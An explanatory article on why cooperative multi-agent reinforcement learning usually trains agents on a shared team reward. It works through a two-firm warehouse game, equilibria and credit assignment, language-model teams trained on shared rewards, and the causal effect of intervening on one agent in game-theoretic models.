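# Shared team rewards in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning and the causal effect of a single agent

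## What is a shared team reward?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, usually computer programs or robots, learn by trial and error in the same environment. When the agents form a team, researchers usually train them on a shared team reward, a single number that every agent receives regardless of what it did itself. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the cooperative part of the field by this shared reward, and newer work such as *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same definition.

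The usual argument for a shared reward is that it gives all the agents the same goal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a causal argument in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They steer a team by intervening on one member, the targeted agent. They argue that a shared reward suits this purpose because maximising the causal effect of the intervention requires observing the team's total utility. Judging this argument requires distinguishing between the reward an agent receives, the result its designer wants, and the effect of acting on one agent.

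### Agents, policies and the team objective

At each step, an agent receives an observation, which may show only part of its surroundings, and picks an action. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated warehouse in which each robot sees only a 3 × 3 patch of the grid. The agent's policy is its rule for turning what it has observed into an action, or into probabilities over actions. After the action, the environment moves to a new state and produces a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many researchers discount later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

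With several agents, the reward depends on what all of them do. Liu and colleagues describe a team as a team reward Markov game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the next state, a reward function R and an episode length L. At each step the agents' actions together form a joint action a. The function R(s, a) gives one number for the state s and that joint action, and every agent receives it. The agents' policies together make up the joint policy π, and the problem is to find the π that maximises

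E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 0 to L.

This expected total is the team objective, and it includes no individual rewards. The objective is what the designer wants, while the reward is the signal the learning algorithm uses. The two match in a plain team reward Markov game, but adding a term to one agent's reward can make them differ.

In this Markov game, each agent's policy can use the full state. The standard model for teams with partial views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It adds a set of possible observations for each agent and a function that gives their probabilities. A single observation may leave out something that matters, so an agent's policy normally takes as input the whole history of only that agent's observations and actions. *Coordination Matters* (2026) gives the objective for this model as J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)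 ], which differs from the formula above only in the discount and in how it counts the steps.

The objective is much easier to write down than to maximise because there are so many possible policies. Amato gives a formula for the number of deterministic policies available to one agent. With two actions, two possible observations and three steps, an agent has 128 policies, so two such agents have 16,384 joint policies. With a fourth step, they have more than a billion.

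In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) start from a general model in which each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ. The Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all these functions are equal. This condition is also called "common reward", "fully cooperative" or "team Markov game".

### The warehouse game

Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with a game small enough to check by hand. Two logistics companies, A and B, share a warehouse and use robots to manage their stock. Each company either organises its goods to save space ("Space") or moves them as fast as it can ("Speed"). The game has one round and the companies observe nothing, so a policy is either a fixed choice or a probability of choosing Space. The last column of the table shows the sum of the two payoffs. Using that sum as a shared reward makes the game a team task.

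| A chooses | B chooses | A's payoff | B's payoff | Team sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Space | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Space | Speed | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Speed | Space | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Speed | Speed | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Suppose first that each firm cares only about its own payoff. If both choose Space, each gets 9, and a firm that switches to Speed by itself gets 6. If both choose Speed, each gets 5, and a firm that switches to Space by itself gets 3. Both matching pairs are therefore equilibria. The mismatched pairs are not, because the firm on Space gets 3 and could have 5 by switching. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which each firm chooses Space with probability 0.4 and expects 5.4.)

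The payoffs have the same ranking as in the Stag Hunt, a classic game about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Speed guarantees a firm at least 5, while Space can leave it with 3. But in the warehouse game, Space does better on average against a partner that picks at random, earning 6 compared with 5.5 for Speed. In the version of the Stag Hunt that Albrecht and colleagues use, hunting the hare does better against a random partner.

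If both firms instead receive the team sum as a shared reward, both matching pairs are still equilibria, because a lone switch lowers the team's reward from 18 to 9 or from 10 to 9. Under a shared reward, a joint policy that maximises the team objective is always an equilibrium, since any gain for one agent would be a gain for the team. However, an equilibrium does not always maximise the team objective. Liu and colleagues write that maximising the objective of a team reward Markov game is equivalent to reaching a Nash equilibrium, but Speed–Speed is a counterexample. Another is the "climbing" game in the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, where two agents always receive identical rewards. It has one equilibrium worth 11 and another worth 7, and a single agent that strays from the better one can lower the team's reward by 41 points, to −30.

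### Four ways of rewarding a team

Suppose firm A chooses Space and firm B chooses Speed. Under a shared reward, each firm receives 9. Papoudakis and colleagues use a shared reward in all 25 of their tasks.

Under purely individual rewards, A receives 3 and B receives 6. Level-based foraging is a common test-bed for this. Agents move around a grid and collect food. Each agent and each item has a level, and a group can pick up an item only if the agents' levels add up to at least the item's. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent earns a reward only for food it helped collect, in proportion to the food's level. The rewards are scaled so that the agents' returns sum to one once the team has collected all the food.

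A designer can also keep the shared reward and add a shaping reward, which is given during training but is not part of the task. If A gets a bonus of 2 for choosing Space, then A receives 11 and B receives 9. Speed–Speed is no longer an equilibrium, because A would get 11 by leaving it and 10 by staying. Liu and colleagues use a scheme of this kind, in which all the agents receive the task reward and only the targeted agent receives a second term. In one experiment, that term is the negative of the agent's distance to a chosen landmark. They also count the second term in the total utility they want to maximise, so it is partly a training aid and partly a second goal. The individual and shared rewards can also arrive at different times. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), each agent receives its own reward at every step, and the whole team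 receives a global reward at the end of the episode.

The remaining arrangement is a weighted mix, in which an agent receives (1 − w) times a team reward plus w times an individual one. *Simple Spread*, an environment in the multi-agent learning library PettingZoo, works this way. Three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. The team reward is minus the sum of the distances from each landmark to its nearest agent, and the individual reward is −1 for each collision. The default weight is 0.5. If the three distances add up to 2 and two of the agents collide, those two receive −1.5 each and the third receives −1. Papoudakis and colleagues include a task called Spread from the same family but give all agents identical rewards, so readers cannot tell from a task's name alone which reward the agents were trained on.

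### Where the team's number comes from

In some tasks, the only natural reward is one for the whole team. In the card game Hanabi, players build shared piles of cards in ascending order, and each card on a pile counts equally for every player. The team part of the reward in *Simple Spread* is similar, because a landmark counts as covered no matter which agent stands on it.

In other tasks the team reward is a sum of individual rewards, as in the warehouse game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant in which each agent has its own reward function, possibly hidden from the others, and the team's goal is to maximize the average reward. For a fixed number of agents, the same joint policies maximize the average and the sum.

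When the team reward is a sum, a designer can give every agent the total or give each agent its own part. The parts carry some information about who did what, but they can also depend on other agents' actions. For example, A's payoff from Space is 9 or 3 depending on B. When the reward is defined only for the team, it has no individual parts. Finding an agent's contribution then requires estimating it, which is the problem of credit assignment.

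The same task can have several team rewards. For level-based foraging, Albrecht and colleagues describe a common-reward version, in which every agent gets +1 whenever any agent collects an item, and an individual version, in which only the agents that collect the item get +1. Summing the individual rewards gives a different team reward from the common one, because an item that two agents collect together counts twice.

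### Learning separately or together

The choice of reward is separate from the choice of what information the agents learn from. In independent learning, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The drawback is that this environment keeps changing as the teammates learn. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm can use information from all the agents during training, but each agent's finished policy uses only that agent's observations. For example, a network that estimates how well the team is doing may take every agent's observations as input during training, and the designer discards it afterwards. Amato calls this approach the most common. Of the nine algorithms that Papoudakis and colleagues compared, six use it and three are independent learners.

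In a small experiment, Albrecht and colleagues compared independent learning with a central method, in which one learner chooses the actions of the whole team. Two agents had to collect two items on an 11 × 11 grid. A single agent could collect one item for a reward of 1/3, while the other item needed both agents and gave each of them 1/3. The independent learners trained on their own rewards and the central learner on the sum. Both methods learned the same optimal behaviour, which takes 13 steps, but the independent learners learned it sooner because each had to explore 6 actions in a state, compared with 36 for the central learner. Individual rewards did not lead the agents away from the team's optimum in this task, but no agent could gain at a teammate's expense.

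### Observing an action and setting it

An observed link between an agent's action and the team's reward need not be the effect of that action. Suppose the warehouse manager posts a notice each morning, "Space" on half of the days and "Speed" on the other half, and both firms follow it. In the records, the team sum is 18 on days when A chose Space and 10 on days when A chose Speed, a difference of 8. Suppose instead that someone outside the game sets A's choice to Space every day, while B still follows the notice. The team then gets 18 on half of the days and 9 on the rest, an average of 13.5. If the outsider sets A's choice to Speed, the average is 9.5. The difference is now 4, half of the difference in the records. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention, written do(A = Space), and causal models distinguish it precisely from observing the variable. The size of an effect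 also depends on the baseline. With no intervention, the team averages 14, so forcing A to choose Space lowers the average by half a point. Space did better than Speed in both comparisons above, but forcing it means that A no longer matches B on days when the notice says "Speed".

### Three meanings of "influence"

An agent's influence can mean its effect on the team's outcome, that is, how much the team reward changes if the agent acts differently and its teammates do not. In the warehouse game, A's effect depends on B's choice. Moving A from Speed to Space raises the team sum from 9 to 18 if B is on Space, but lowers it from 10 to 9 if B is on Speed.

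They may also mean the agent's effect on a teammate's behaviour. If the firms choose only once, at the same time, A's choice cannot change B's, so this effect is zero. If they play many rounds and B adapts, B will follow A to either option, because B always gets a higher reward by matching A. This influence can harm the team. For example, if both firms are on Space and A moves permanently to Speed, B follows and the team sum falls from 18 to 10.

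Liu and colleagues instead study how intervening on the agent changes the outcome. If firms A and B are both on Speed and an intervention fixes A's choice at Space, the team sum drops from 10 to 9 while B stays on Speed, then rises to 18 once B adapts. If both firms start on Space, the same intervention changes nothing, even though A's choice of Space is then worth 9 points to the team.

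## Why do most cooperative teams train on a shared reward?

Liu and colleagues published their causal argument for a shared reward in 2025, but the convention is decades older. Researchers usually justify it by incentives, stability and ease of training, not by the effect of an intervention.

### From team theory to deep learning

The idea of a team with one common payoff comes from economics. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), the economist Jacob Marschak studied organisations whose members want the same thing but have different information. Marschak and Roy Radner developed it further in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Because the members agree about the payoff, the theory leaves out conflicts of interest and concentrates on what each member should know and which rule each should follow.

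In 1996, Craig Boutilier applied the common payoff to tasks with many steps. His model, the multi-agent Markov decision process, has a single reward function and lets every agent see the full state. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied agents that learn by repeatedly playing the same one-shot game, with every agent's reward coming from the same distribution. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues then removed the assumption that every agent sees the full state, which gave the Dec-POMDP. This made the problem much harder, and Amato describes the worst-case difficulty of solving a finite Dec-POMDP optimally as essentially doubly exponential.

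The deep learning methods of the late 2010s kept the single reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2018) introduced one such method in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward*. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, sort the methods for team-reward problems into two families. In one, every agent maximises the shared total. In the other, the algorithm works out a separate value for each agent from the team's reward, so the agents learn from different signals even though the environment usually supplies only one reward.

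### The best joint policy is an equilibrium

Let π* be a joint policy that maximises the team objective J(π). If agent i alone changes its policy to πᵢ′, the result is just another joint policy, so

J(πᵢ′, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ J(π*),

where π*₋ᵢ stands for the teammates' unchanged policies. Under a shared reward, both sides are also agent i's own expected return, so agent i gains nothing by changing.

The last step fails for individual rewards. This does no harm in the warehouse game, because Space–Space is an equilibrium under either kind of reward. But suppose a firm alone on Speed earned 12 instead of 6. Space–Space would still have the highest sum, 18 compared with 15 for a mismatched pair. However, either firm could earn 12 instead of 9 by switching to Speed alone, and the only equilibrium would be Speed–Speed, with a sum of 10. If both firms received the sum, the only equilibrium would be Space–Space.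 According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) in *Shapley Q-value*, designers use a shared reward "to force cooperation" because a Nash equilibrium is about individual rewards and contains no explicit incentive to cooperate.

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) found a conflict of this kind in teams of four small language models. Each agent received a private number and could message the others at any time. The team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in ascending order. In the main version, every agent received the same team reward. In a comparison version, an agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct. The teams with a shared reward solved 93% of new problems, compared with 13% for the teams with individual rewards.

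The reason is that an agent's own number helps only its teammates. Under individual rewards, more and more agents waited to read the other numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending theirs. In a second task, the agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. The two kinds of reward produced no significant difference in this task, because each agent could use its teammates' reports to earn its own reward. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so the size of the gap in the first task may depend partly on chance, but the decline in agents sending their numbers fits the explanation.

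### Why improvement has to stop

Under a shared reward, a change by one agent that raises its own reward raises every teammate's reward by the same amount. In a one-shot game with finitely many actions, this means that the agents will reach an equilibrium if they take turns and each switches its action only when that increases its reward. Each switch increases the team's reward, so the team can never return to an earlier combination of actions. Since there are only finitely many combinations, the switching must stop, and it can stop only where no agent gains by switching alone, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

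Individual rewards do not guarantee that agents will eventually stop switching actions. If A earned a point for matching B and B earned a point for differing from A, they would keep switching forever. Games with a shared reward are the simplest example of potential games, in which a single function tracks what any agent gains by switching alone. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described potential games in 1996.

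The argument assumes that the agents know the payoffs and move one at a time. Suppose firm A starts on Space and firm B on Speed, for a team sum of 9. If A moves first, the firms reach Speed–Speed and stop there with a sum of 10. If B moves first, they reach Space–Space, with a sum of 18. If both move at once, they swap choices and the sum is still 9.

Learning agents often change at the same time, and they have to estimate payoffs from experience. Claus and Boutilier state a convergence theorem for agents that use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns. If the agents keep trying every action, but explore less and less and give new results gradually less weight, the probability that they are playing an equilibrium approaches one. Claus and Boutilier support the theorem with an informal argument and warn that in complicated games convergence may take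 too long for the guarantee to be of much practical use.

### Dividing the reward equally

With a shared reward, nobody has to decide how much of the result each agent deserves. Wang and colleagues show that this amounts to an equal division. Let v be the team's expected total and n the number of agents, and give each agent xᵢ = v/n. The shares add up to v. Dividing by a fixed positive number does not change which policy is best, so for each agent i

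arg max v = arg max v/n = arg max xᵢ,

where "arg max" means the policy πᵢ that gives the highest value, with the teammates' policies held fixed. The values themselves differ. At Space–Space, for example, each firm receives 18 under the shared sum and 9 under an equal division.

In the warehouse game, splitting the total payoff equally changes what each firm gets only when the two choose differently, because firms that make the same choice already earn half each. When they differ, the firm on Space gets 4.5 instead of 3, and the firm on Speed gets 4.5 instead of 6. The equal split therefore works like a contract that compensates a firm for choosing Space when the other does not.

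The two schemes are no longer equivalent when an agent also receives a private reward. Suppose B is on Space and A can earn a private bonus for choosing Speed. The bonus must exceed 9 to make A switch from Space if each agent receives the full sum, but only 4.5 if they divide the sum equally.

Wang and colleagues describe the equal division partly to criticize it, because it ignores what each agent contributed and does not guarantee that the team finds its best policy. They propose dividing the value by contribution instead. However, the later *SHAQ* paper shows that in its model an equal division is correct when every agent acts optimally, so the algorithm has to learn different weights only for suboptimal actions.

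Researchers still have to choose how to calculate the shared reward. Jha and colleagues count a team as successful if at least one agent gives the right answer. They rejected summing over the agents because larger teams would earn more simply for their size. They also rejected averaging because it would reward each agent for being right itself and so encourage the agents to solve the problem separately. A successful team receives 1, minus up to 0.25 for the amount of text its agents generate. For example, a team that succeeds using half of its text allowance receives 0.875.

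### One number to learn from

A single reward also simplifies centralised training, because one critic (the network that estimates how well the team is doing during training) can serve all the agents. With n different rewards, the algorithm would have to estimate n different returns.

Value decomposition also makes use of the single number. Sunehag and colleagues approximate the team's value for a joint action as a sum of separate values, one for each agent:

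Q(h, a) ≈ Σᵢ Q̃ᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ).

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed and aᵢ is its action. Training compares only the sum with the team's reward, and the networks learn the separate parts, so the designer doesn't have to specify them. After training, each agent chooses the action with the highest value in its own part. Together these choices maximise the sum, and no agent needs the others' observations. Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs on seven two-player maze tasks. All of them learned from the same joint reward, but the designs with value decomposition did better than independent learners and central controllers without it.

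In the warehouse game, the best additive fit to the four team sums gives each firm 7.75 for Space and 3.75 for Speed. It predicts 15.5 for Space–Space, 11.5 for a mismatched pair and 7.5 for Speed–Speed. Each prediction is off by 2.5, but both firms still choose Space.

### What sharing changes in the warehouse game

Suppose that A expects B to choose Space with probability q. If A cares only about its own payoff, its expected earnings are

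Space: 9q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 6q

Speed: 6q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + q.

Space is better when q is above 0.4. If A receives the team sum, the expected rewards are

Space: 18q + 9(1 − q) = 9 + 9q

Speed: 9q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − q.

Space is now better when q is above 0.1. With individual payoffs, A loses 2 points by choosing Space if B chooses Speed, because it gets 3 instead of 5, and gains 3 points if B chooses Space. With the shared sum, A risks 1 point to gain 9, so it needs much less confidence that B will choose Space.

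This makes a good start more likely. If each firm's initial belief about the other is a probability drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, both firms choose Space in the first round 36% of the time under individual payoffs and 81% of the time under the shared sum.

However, Speed–Speed is still an equilibrium under the shared sum. If each firm is nearly certain that the other will choose Speed, both choose it, and each then sees its belief confirmed.

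Some teams do not have this problem. Radner proved in 1962 that in a one-shot team problem with a smooth, concave payoff, rules that no member can improve alone are also the best rules for the team. Roughly, a payoff is concave if a compromise between two plans does at least as well as the average of their results. The warehouse game's payoff is not concave. Always choosing Speed and always choosing Space earn the team 10 and 18, an average of 14, but if each firm compromises by tossing a coin, the team averages only 11.5.

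### The climbing game

In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, agents A and B each have three actions, and both receive the number in the table. The game has two equilibria, worth 11 and 7.

| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The equilibria are (a0, b0) and (a1, b1). At the start, both agents explore almost at random, so the penalties of −30 lower the average reward of the actions in these two pairs. With a random partner, A averages −6.3 with a0, −7.7 with a1 and 3.7 with a2. B does best on average with b2.

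In the experiment, the agents therefore first settled on (a2, b2), which gives a reward of 5. This is not an equilibrium, because B could get 6 by switching to b1 while A kept playing a2. B eventually switched. A then found that a1 gave 7 against b1 and switched too, and the agents stayed at (a1, b1). Each switch improved the shared reward, as the argument about one-at-a-time improvement requires, but the agents ended up with 7 instead of 11.

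To reach 11 from there, both agents have to change together, because the team gets −30 if only one of them does. If B mixes b0 and b1, a0 is A's best choice only when B plays b0 more than about 77% of the time. Additive value decomposition does not necessarily help. An additive fit that weights all nine results equally leads the agents to choose a2 and b2, for a reward of 5.

Claus and Boutilier tried to solve this by changing how the agents explore, without changing the reward. They tested the approach in another game, with two equilibria worth 10, one worth 2, and penalties for some failed attempts to coordinate. Their agents estimated the value of every combination of actions and favoured actions that could earn a high reward if the partner chose a matching one. A version that used only this optimistic estimate did poorly, because the agents did not settle on the same one of the two best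 equilibria. A second version also weighed how likely the partner was to match, and a third mixed the optimistic estimate with an ordinary one. Both reached an equilibrium worth 10 every time, while ordinary exploration sometimes ended at the one worth 2.

### Teams of language models

Developers now use shared rewards for teams of language models that cooperate by exchanging text. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists MAPoRL, a 2025 training method, as one that broadcasts the team's reward to every agent.

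*s³* does the same, and its training rule shows what this involves. The algorithm sends eight separate teams to work on the same problem. Every piece of text that any member of team g wrote then receives the same training signal,

A_g = (R_g − R̄) / σ,

where R_g is the team's reward and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) If four teams score 0.8 and the other four score 0, all the text from the successful teams gets a signal of about +1 and all the text from the others gets about −1. Training makes the first kind of text more likely and the second kind less likely. A useless message from a successful team gets +1 as well. The method relies on such messages appearing about equally often in successful and failed teams, so that their effects cancel out over many problems.

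*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) used a shared reward on a larger scale. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, and all of them run on the same 120-billion-parameter model. The algorithm doesn't estimate what each agent contributed, although the designers also penalise faulty tool calls and teams that hire fewer specialists than their budget allows. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The baseline was the same model before this training, so the result shows that a large team can learn from a shared reward, but not that individual rewards would have done worse. A shared reward can be a weak learning signal for each agent, but Zarov and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple methods that used only the team's reward matched methods designed to assign credit.

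Purely shared rewards are less dominant here than in the older field, where they are part of the definition of a cooperative task. Zhang collected 84 works and systems up to May 2026, of which 51 are labeled by reward type. Ten of these use a shared reward, 15 use a hybrid of several kinds, and only four use purely individual rewards. Zhang describes hybrids as the default among the larger and more practical systems. However, all 21 methods and systems in the survey's comparison of credit assignment apply the team's reward directly at the team level, whatever else they add. Zhang chose the collection by hand, so the counts do not measure how common each approach is across the field.

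### When designers do not share

Some developers avoid a fully shared reward because they doubt that every agent can learn from it. Kimi K2.5, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot, has an orchestrator that divides a task among up to 100 other agents. Its developers train only the orchestrator and keep the other agents fixed. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers gave unclear credit and unstable training as their reasons. The orchestrator's reward combines the result of the task with bonuses for real parallel work and for getting the other agents to finish. The developers reduce both bonuses to zero during training, leaving only the task result.

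Other designers want to reward particular kinds of behaviour. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a team that learns from separate rewards for sharing information, for requesting it and for each agent's private answer. The algorithm applies different rewards to different parts of one message, since a message may combine a useful fact with a repetition and a question. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares three training set-ups. Two give the shared outcome reward to every agent or role, and one of these adds a penalty for invalid actions. The third combines a team reward with a reward specific to the agent's role. For example, a tool-using agent may be rewarded for writing code that runs properly. Partly individual rewards like these sometimes produce better teams than a shared reward alone.

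In other cases the agents do not belong to one team. If two warehouse companies have different owners, each owner will want robots that maximise its own payoff. The companies could create a shared reward by agreeing to pool their profits and split them equally, but a designer who works for only one company cannot impose that agreement.

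## What is the causal effect of intervening on one agent?

To test Liu and colleagues' causal argument for a shared reward, we need an exact definition of the effect of intervening on one agent. The main difficulty is that the other agents may respond to the intervention.

### The total causal effect

Let x be the value to which someone sets a variable, x* a reference value to compare it with, and y an outcome. The total causal effect, as Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues define it in *Agent-Specific Effects* (2024), is

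P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x*)).

The causal effect of intervening on one agent measures how much more likely an outcome y is when the agent's variable is set to x than when it is set to x*. In the example of the two warehouse firms that follow the manager's morning notice, suppose y is a team sum of 18. If an outsider sets A's choice to Space, the team gets 18 on half of the days. If the outsider sets it to Speed, the team never gets 18, so the effect of Space compared with Speed is 0.5.

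The size of the effect depends on the outcome. For example, setting A to Space instead of Speed has no effect on the probability that the team earns at least 10, which is one half either way. To get the effect on the average reward, multiply each possible reward by the change in its probability and add the results:

18 × 0.5 + 10 × (−0.5) + 9 × 0 = 4.

This is the difference between the two averages, 13.5 and 9.5.

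A total counterfactual effect concerns one case instead of an average. Suppose today's notice read "Speed", both firms followed it and the team got 10. If an outsider had set A's choice to Space, B would still have followed the notice and the team would have got 9, so the effect is −1. On a day when the notice reads "Space", the effect is 0. The average over both kinds of day is −0.5, the same half-point loss as before.

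Estimating a counterfactual effect requires more knowledge than estimating an average effect. An experimenter can estimate an average by setting A's choice on many days, but cannot replay the same day with a different choice. Instead, the experimenter has to infer that day's circumstances from what happened, then work out what the result would have been in those circumstances if A had chosen differently.

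### Influence diagrams

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams in 2003 as a compact way to represent and solve games. Each variable is a node. A chance node, drawn as a circle, is something no agent controls, such as the notice. A decision node, drawn as a square, is one agent's choice. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, is one agent's payoff.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on the variable the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows that variable when it decides, so a missing arrow represents missing information. The arrows cannot form a loop.

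A decision node has no probabilities until the agent picks a decision rule, which gives the probability of each action given what the agent sees. An agent's policy consists of its decision rules. Once every agent has a policy, the diagram gives the probability of every combination of values, and an agent's expected utility is the expected sum of its utility nodes.

The diagram of the warehouse game has a square for each firm's choice and a diamond for each firm's payoff. Each square has an arrow to both diamonds, because each choice affects both payoffs. There is no arrow between the squares, because neither firm sees the other's choice before making its own. With individual payoffs, the diamonds contain 9, 3, 6 and 5. With a shared reward, both contain the team sum. The arrows are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them whether the firms share a reward.

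The notice is a new circle in the diagram, with an arrow to each square. Setting A's choice from outside removes every arrow into A's square but leaves the arrow from the notice to B's, so B still follows the notice and A no longer does.

Koller and Milch also defined a relevance graph, which shows whose decision rules an agent needs to know to find its own best rule. In the warehouse game, each firm needs to know the other's rule, so the arrows go both ways. Liu and colleagues warn that agents searching for their rules separately in such a game may end up with rules that do not match. If an intervention fixes A's rule, the loop disappears, and B only has to find its best reply to that rule.

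### Interventions before and after the agents choose policies

An influence diagram does not show how the agents arrive at their policies. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends it to a causal game, in which arrows must represent causes so that the diagram still gives the right probabilities after an intervention. In the full version, every node has a second node that governs it. The second node is the agent's decision rule if the first is a decision, and otherwise it contains numbers such as a payoff table or the odds that the notice reads "Space".

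Arrows into a decision rule show what the agent takes into account when choosing it. In the warehouse game, A and B each choose a rule based on their own payoff table and the other's rule. Unlike the original arrows, these arrows can form a loop.

The model also needs an assumption about how agents choose. If every agent picks a best reply to the others, and each makes only one decision, the possible results are the Nash equilibria. Since a game can have several equilibria, a question about an intervention can have several answers. The analyst can report all of them, or check whether a claim is true in every equilibrium.

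A post-policy intervention on an agent sets its action after all the agents have chosen their policies, so the other agents' policies stay the same. A pre-policy intervention sets the agent's decision rule before the others choose their policies, and they know about it when they choose. To calculate a post-policy effect, one solves the game and then applies the intervention, whereas for a pre-policy effect the intervention comes first. Hammond and colleagues emphasise that the difference lies in what the agents know when they choose their policies, not in who moves first in the game.

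The main example is a job market. A worker, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, decides whether to go to university. An automated hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree but not whether they are lazy. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if they are hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. In one equilibrium, every worker gets a degree and the system hires only people with degrees, which gives the worker an expected payoff of 3.5.

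Suppose a lottery now sends half the workers to university, regardless of temperament. If the firm keeps its hiring rule, workers without a degree get nothing, and the average payoff falls to 1.75. If the firm knows about the lottery before it chooses its rule, it has no reason to look at degrees. It gains 0.5 on average by hiring a random worker and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so it hires everybody. Hammond and colleagues calculate that the worker's expected payoff is then 4.25. The lottery therefore lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.75 if the firm cannot adapt its rule, and raises it by 0.75 if it can.

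### The effect in the warehouse game

Suppose the warehouse firms receive the team sum as a shared reward and both choose Speed, which gives a reward of 10. An intervention then makes A choose Space.

As before, the team then gets 9 if B keeps its policy and 18 if B adapts. The post-policy effect is 9 − 10 = −1 and the pre-policy effect is 18 − 10 = +8, so the intervention helps the team only if B adapts.

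The effect also depends on what the firms were doing before the intervention. The shared-reward game has three equilibria, including one in which each firm chooses Space with probability 0.1. The table shows the outcome in each equilibrium when the intervention makes firm A choose Space, with the effect in brackets.

| Before the intervention | Team reward | After, if B keeps its policy | After, if B adapts |
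|---|---|---|---|
| Both on Speed | 10 | 9 (−1) | 18 (+8) |
| Both on Space | 18 | 18 (0) | 18 (0) |
| Each on Space with probability 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 (0) | 18 (+8.1) |

These effects compare an intervention with no intervention. The total causal effect can instead compare setting A to Space with setting A to Speed. If B adapts, the team gets 18 when A is set to Space and 10 when A is set to Speed, so the effect is +8. This holds wherever the firms started, because B has exactly one best reply to each fixed choice by A. If B keeps its policy, the effect is −1 when B is on Speed, +9 when B is on Space and 0 when B mixes.

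Real learners usually take time to adapt. Suppose the firms play 20 rounds and B needs k rounds to switch to Space. The team loses 1 point in each of the first k rounds and gains 8 in each remaining round, for a total effect of 160 − 9k. This total is positive if B switches within 17 rounds. But if B needs six rounds, someone who measures the effect after five will see only a loss.

A teammate that keeps its policy may still change its action. Suppose A moves first and B's policy is to copy the choice it sees. Setting A's choice to Space then leads B to choose Space too, and the team gets 18 without any change in B's policy. Post-policy effects can therefore include teammates' responses, as long as their existing policies prescribe those responses.

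### When only some agents know

Hammond and colleagues define two cases, one in which every agent knows about the intervention before choosing a policy and one in which no agent does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows each agent to know about some interventions and not others.

They build every intervention from four operations: fixing a variable, fixing the rule or numbers behind it, adding a variable and removing one. They prove that these operations can always be ordered so that each agent chooses its policy when the game is in the state that the agent sees. An algorithm can then work through the ordered list. It solves the game in its current state, fixes the policies of agents that will see no further changes, makes the next changes and solves the game again. The list may include a change that a later step reverses, which represents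 an agent with a false belief about the game.

Mishra and colleagues apply this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob each serve one year in prison if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one cooperates, that prisoner serves five years and the other goes free. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and serve four years in total. Suppose an outsider now lets both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. From Alice's point of view, mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium as well as mutual defection. Bob doesn't know about the change, so he still defects. If Alice picks one of the two options at random, the prisoners serve an average of 4.5 years in total, which is more than the original four because only Alice knew about the more generous rule.

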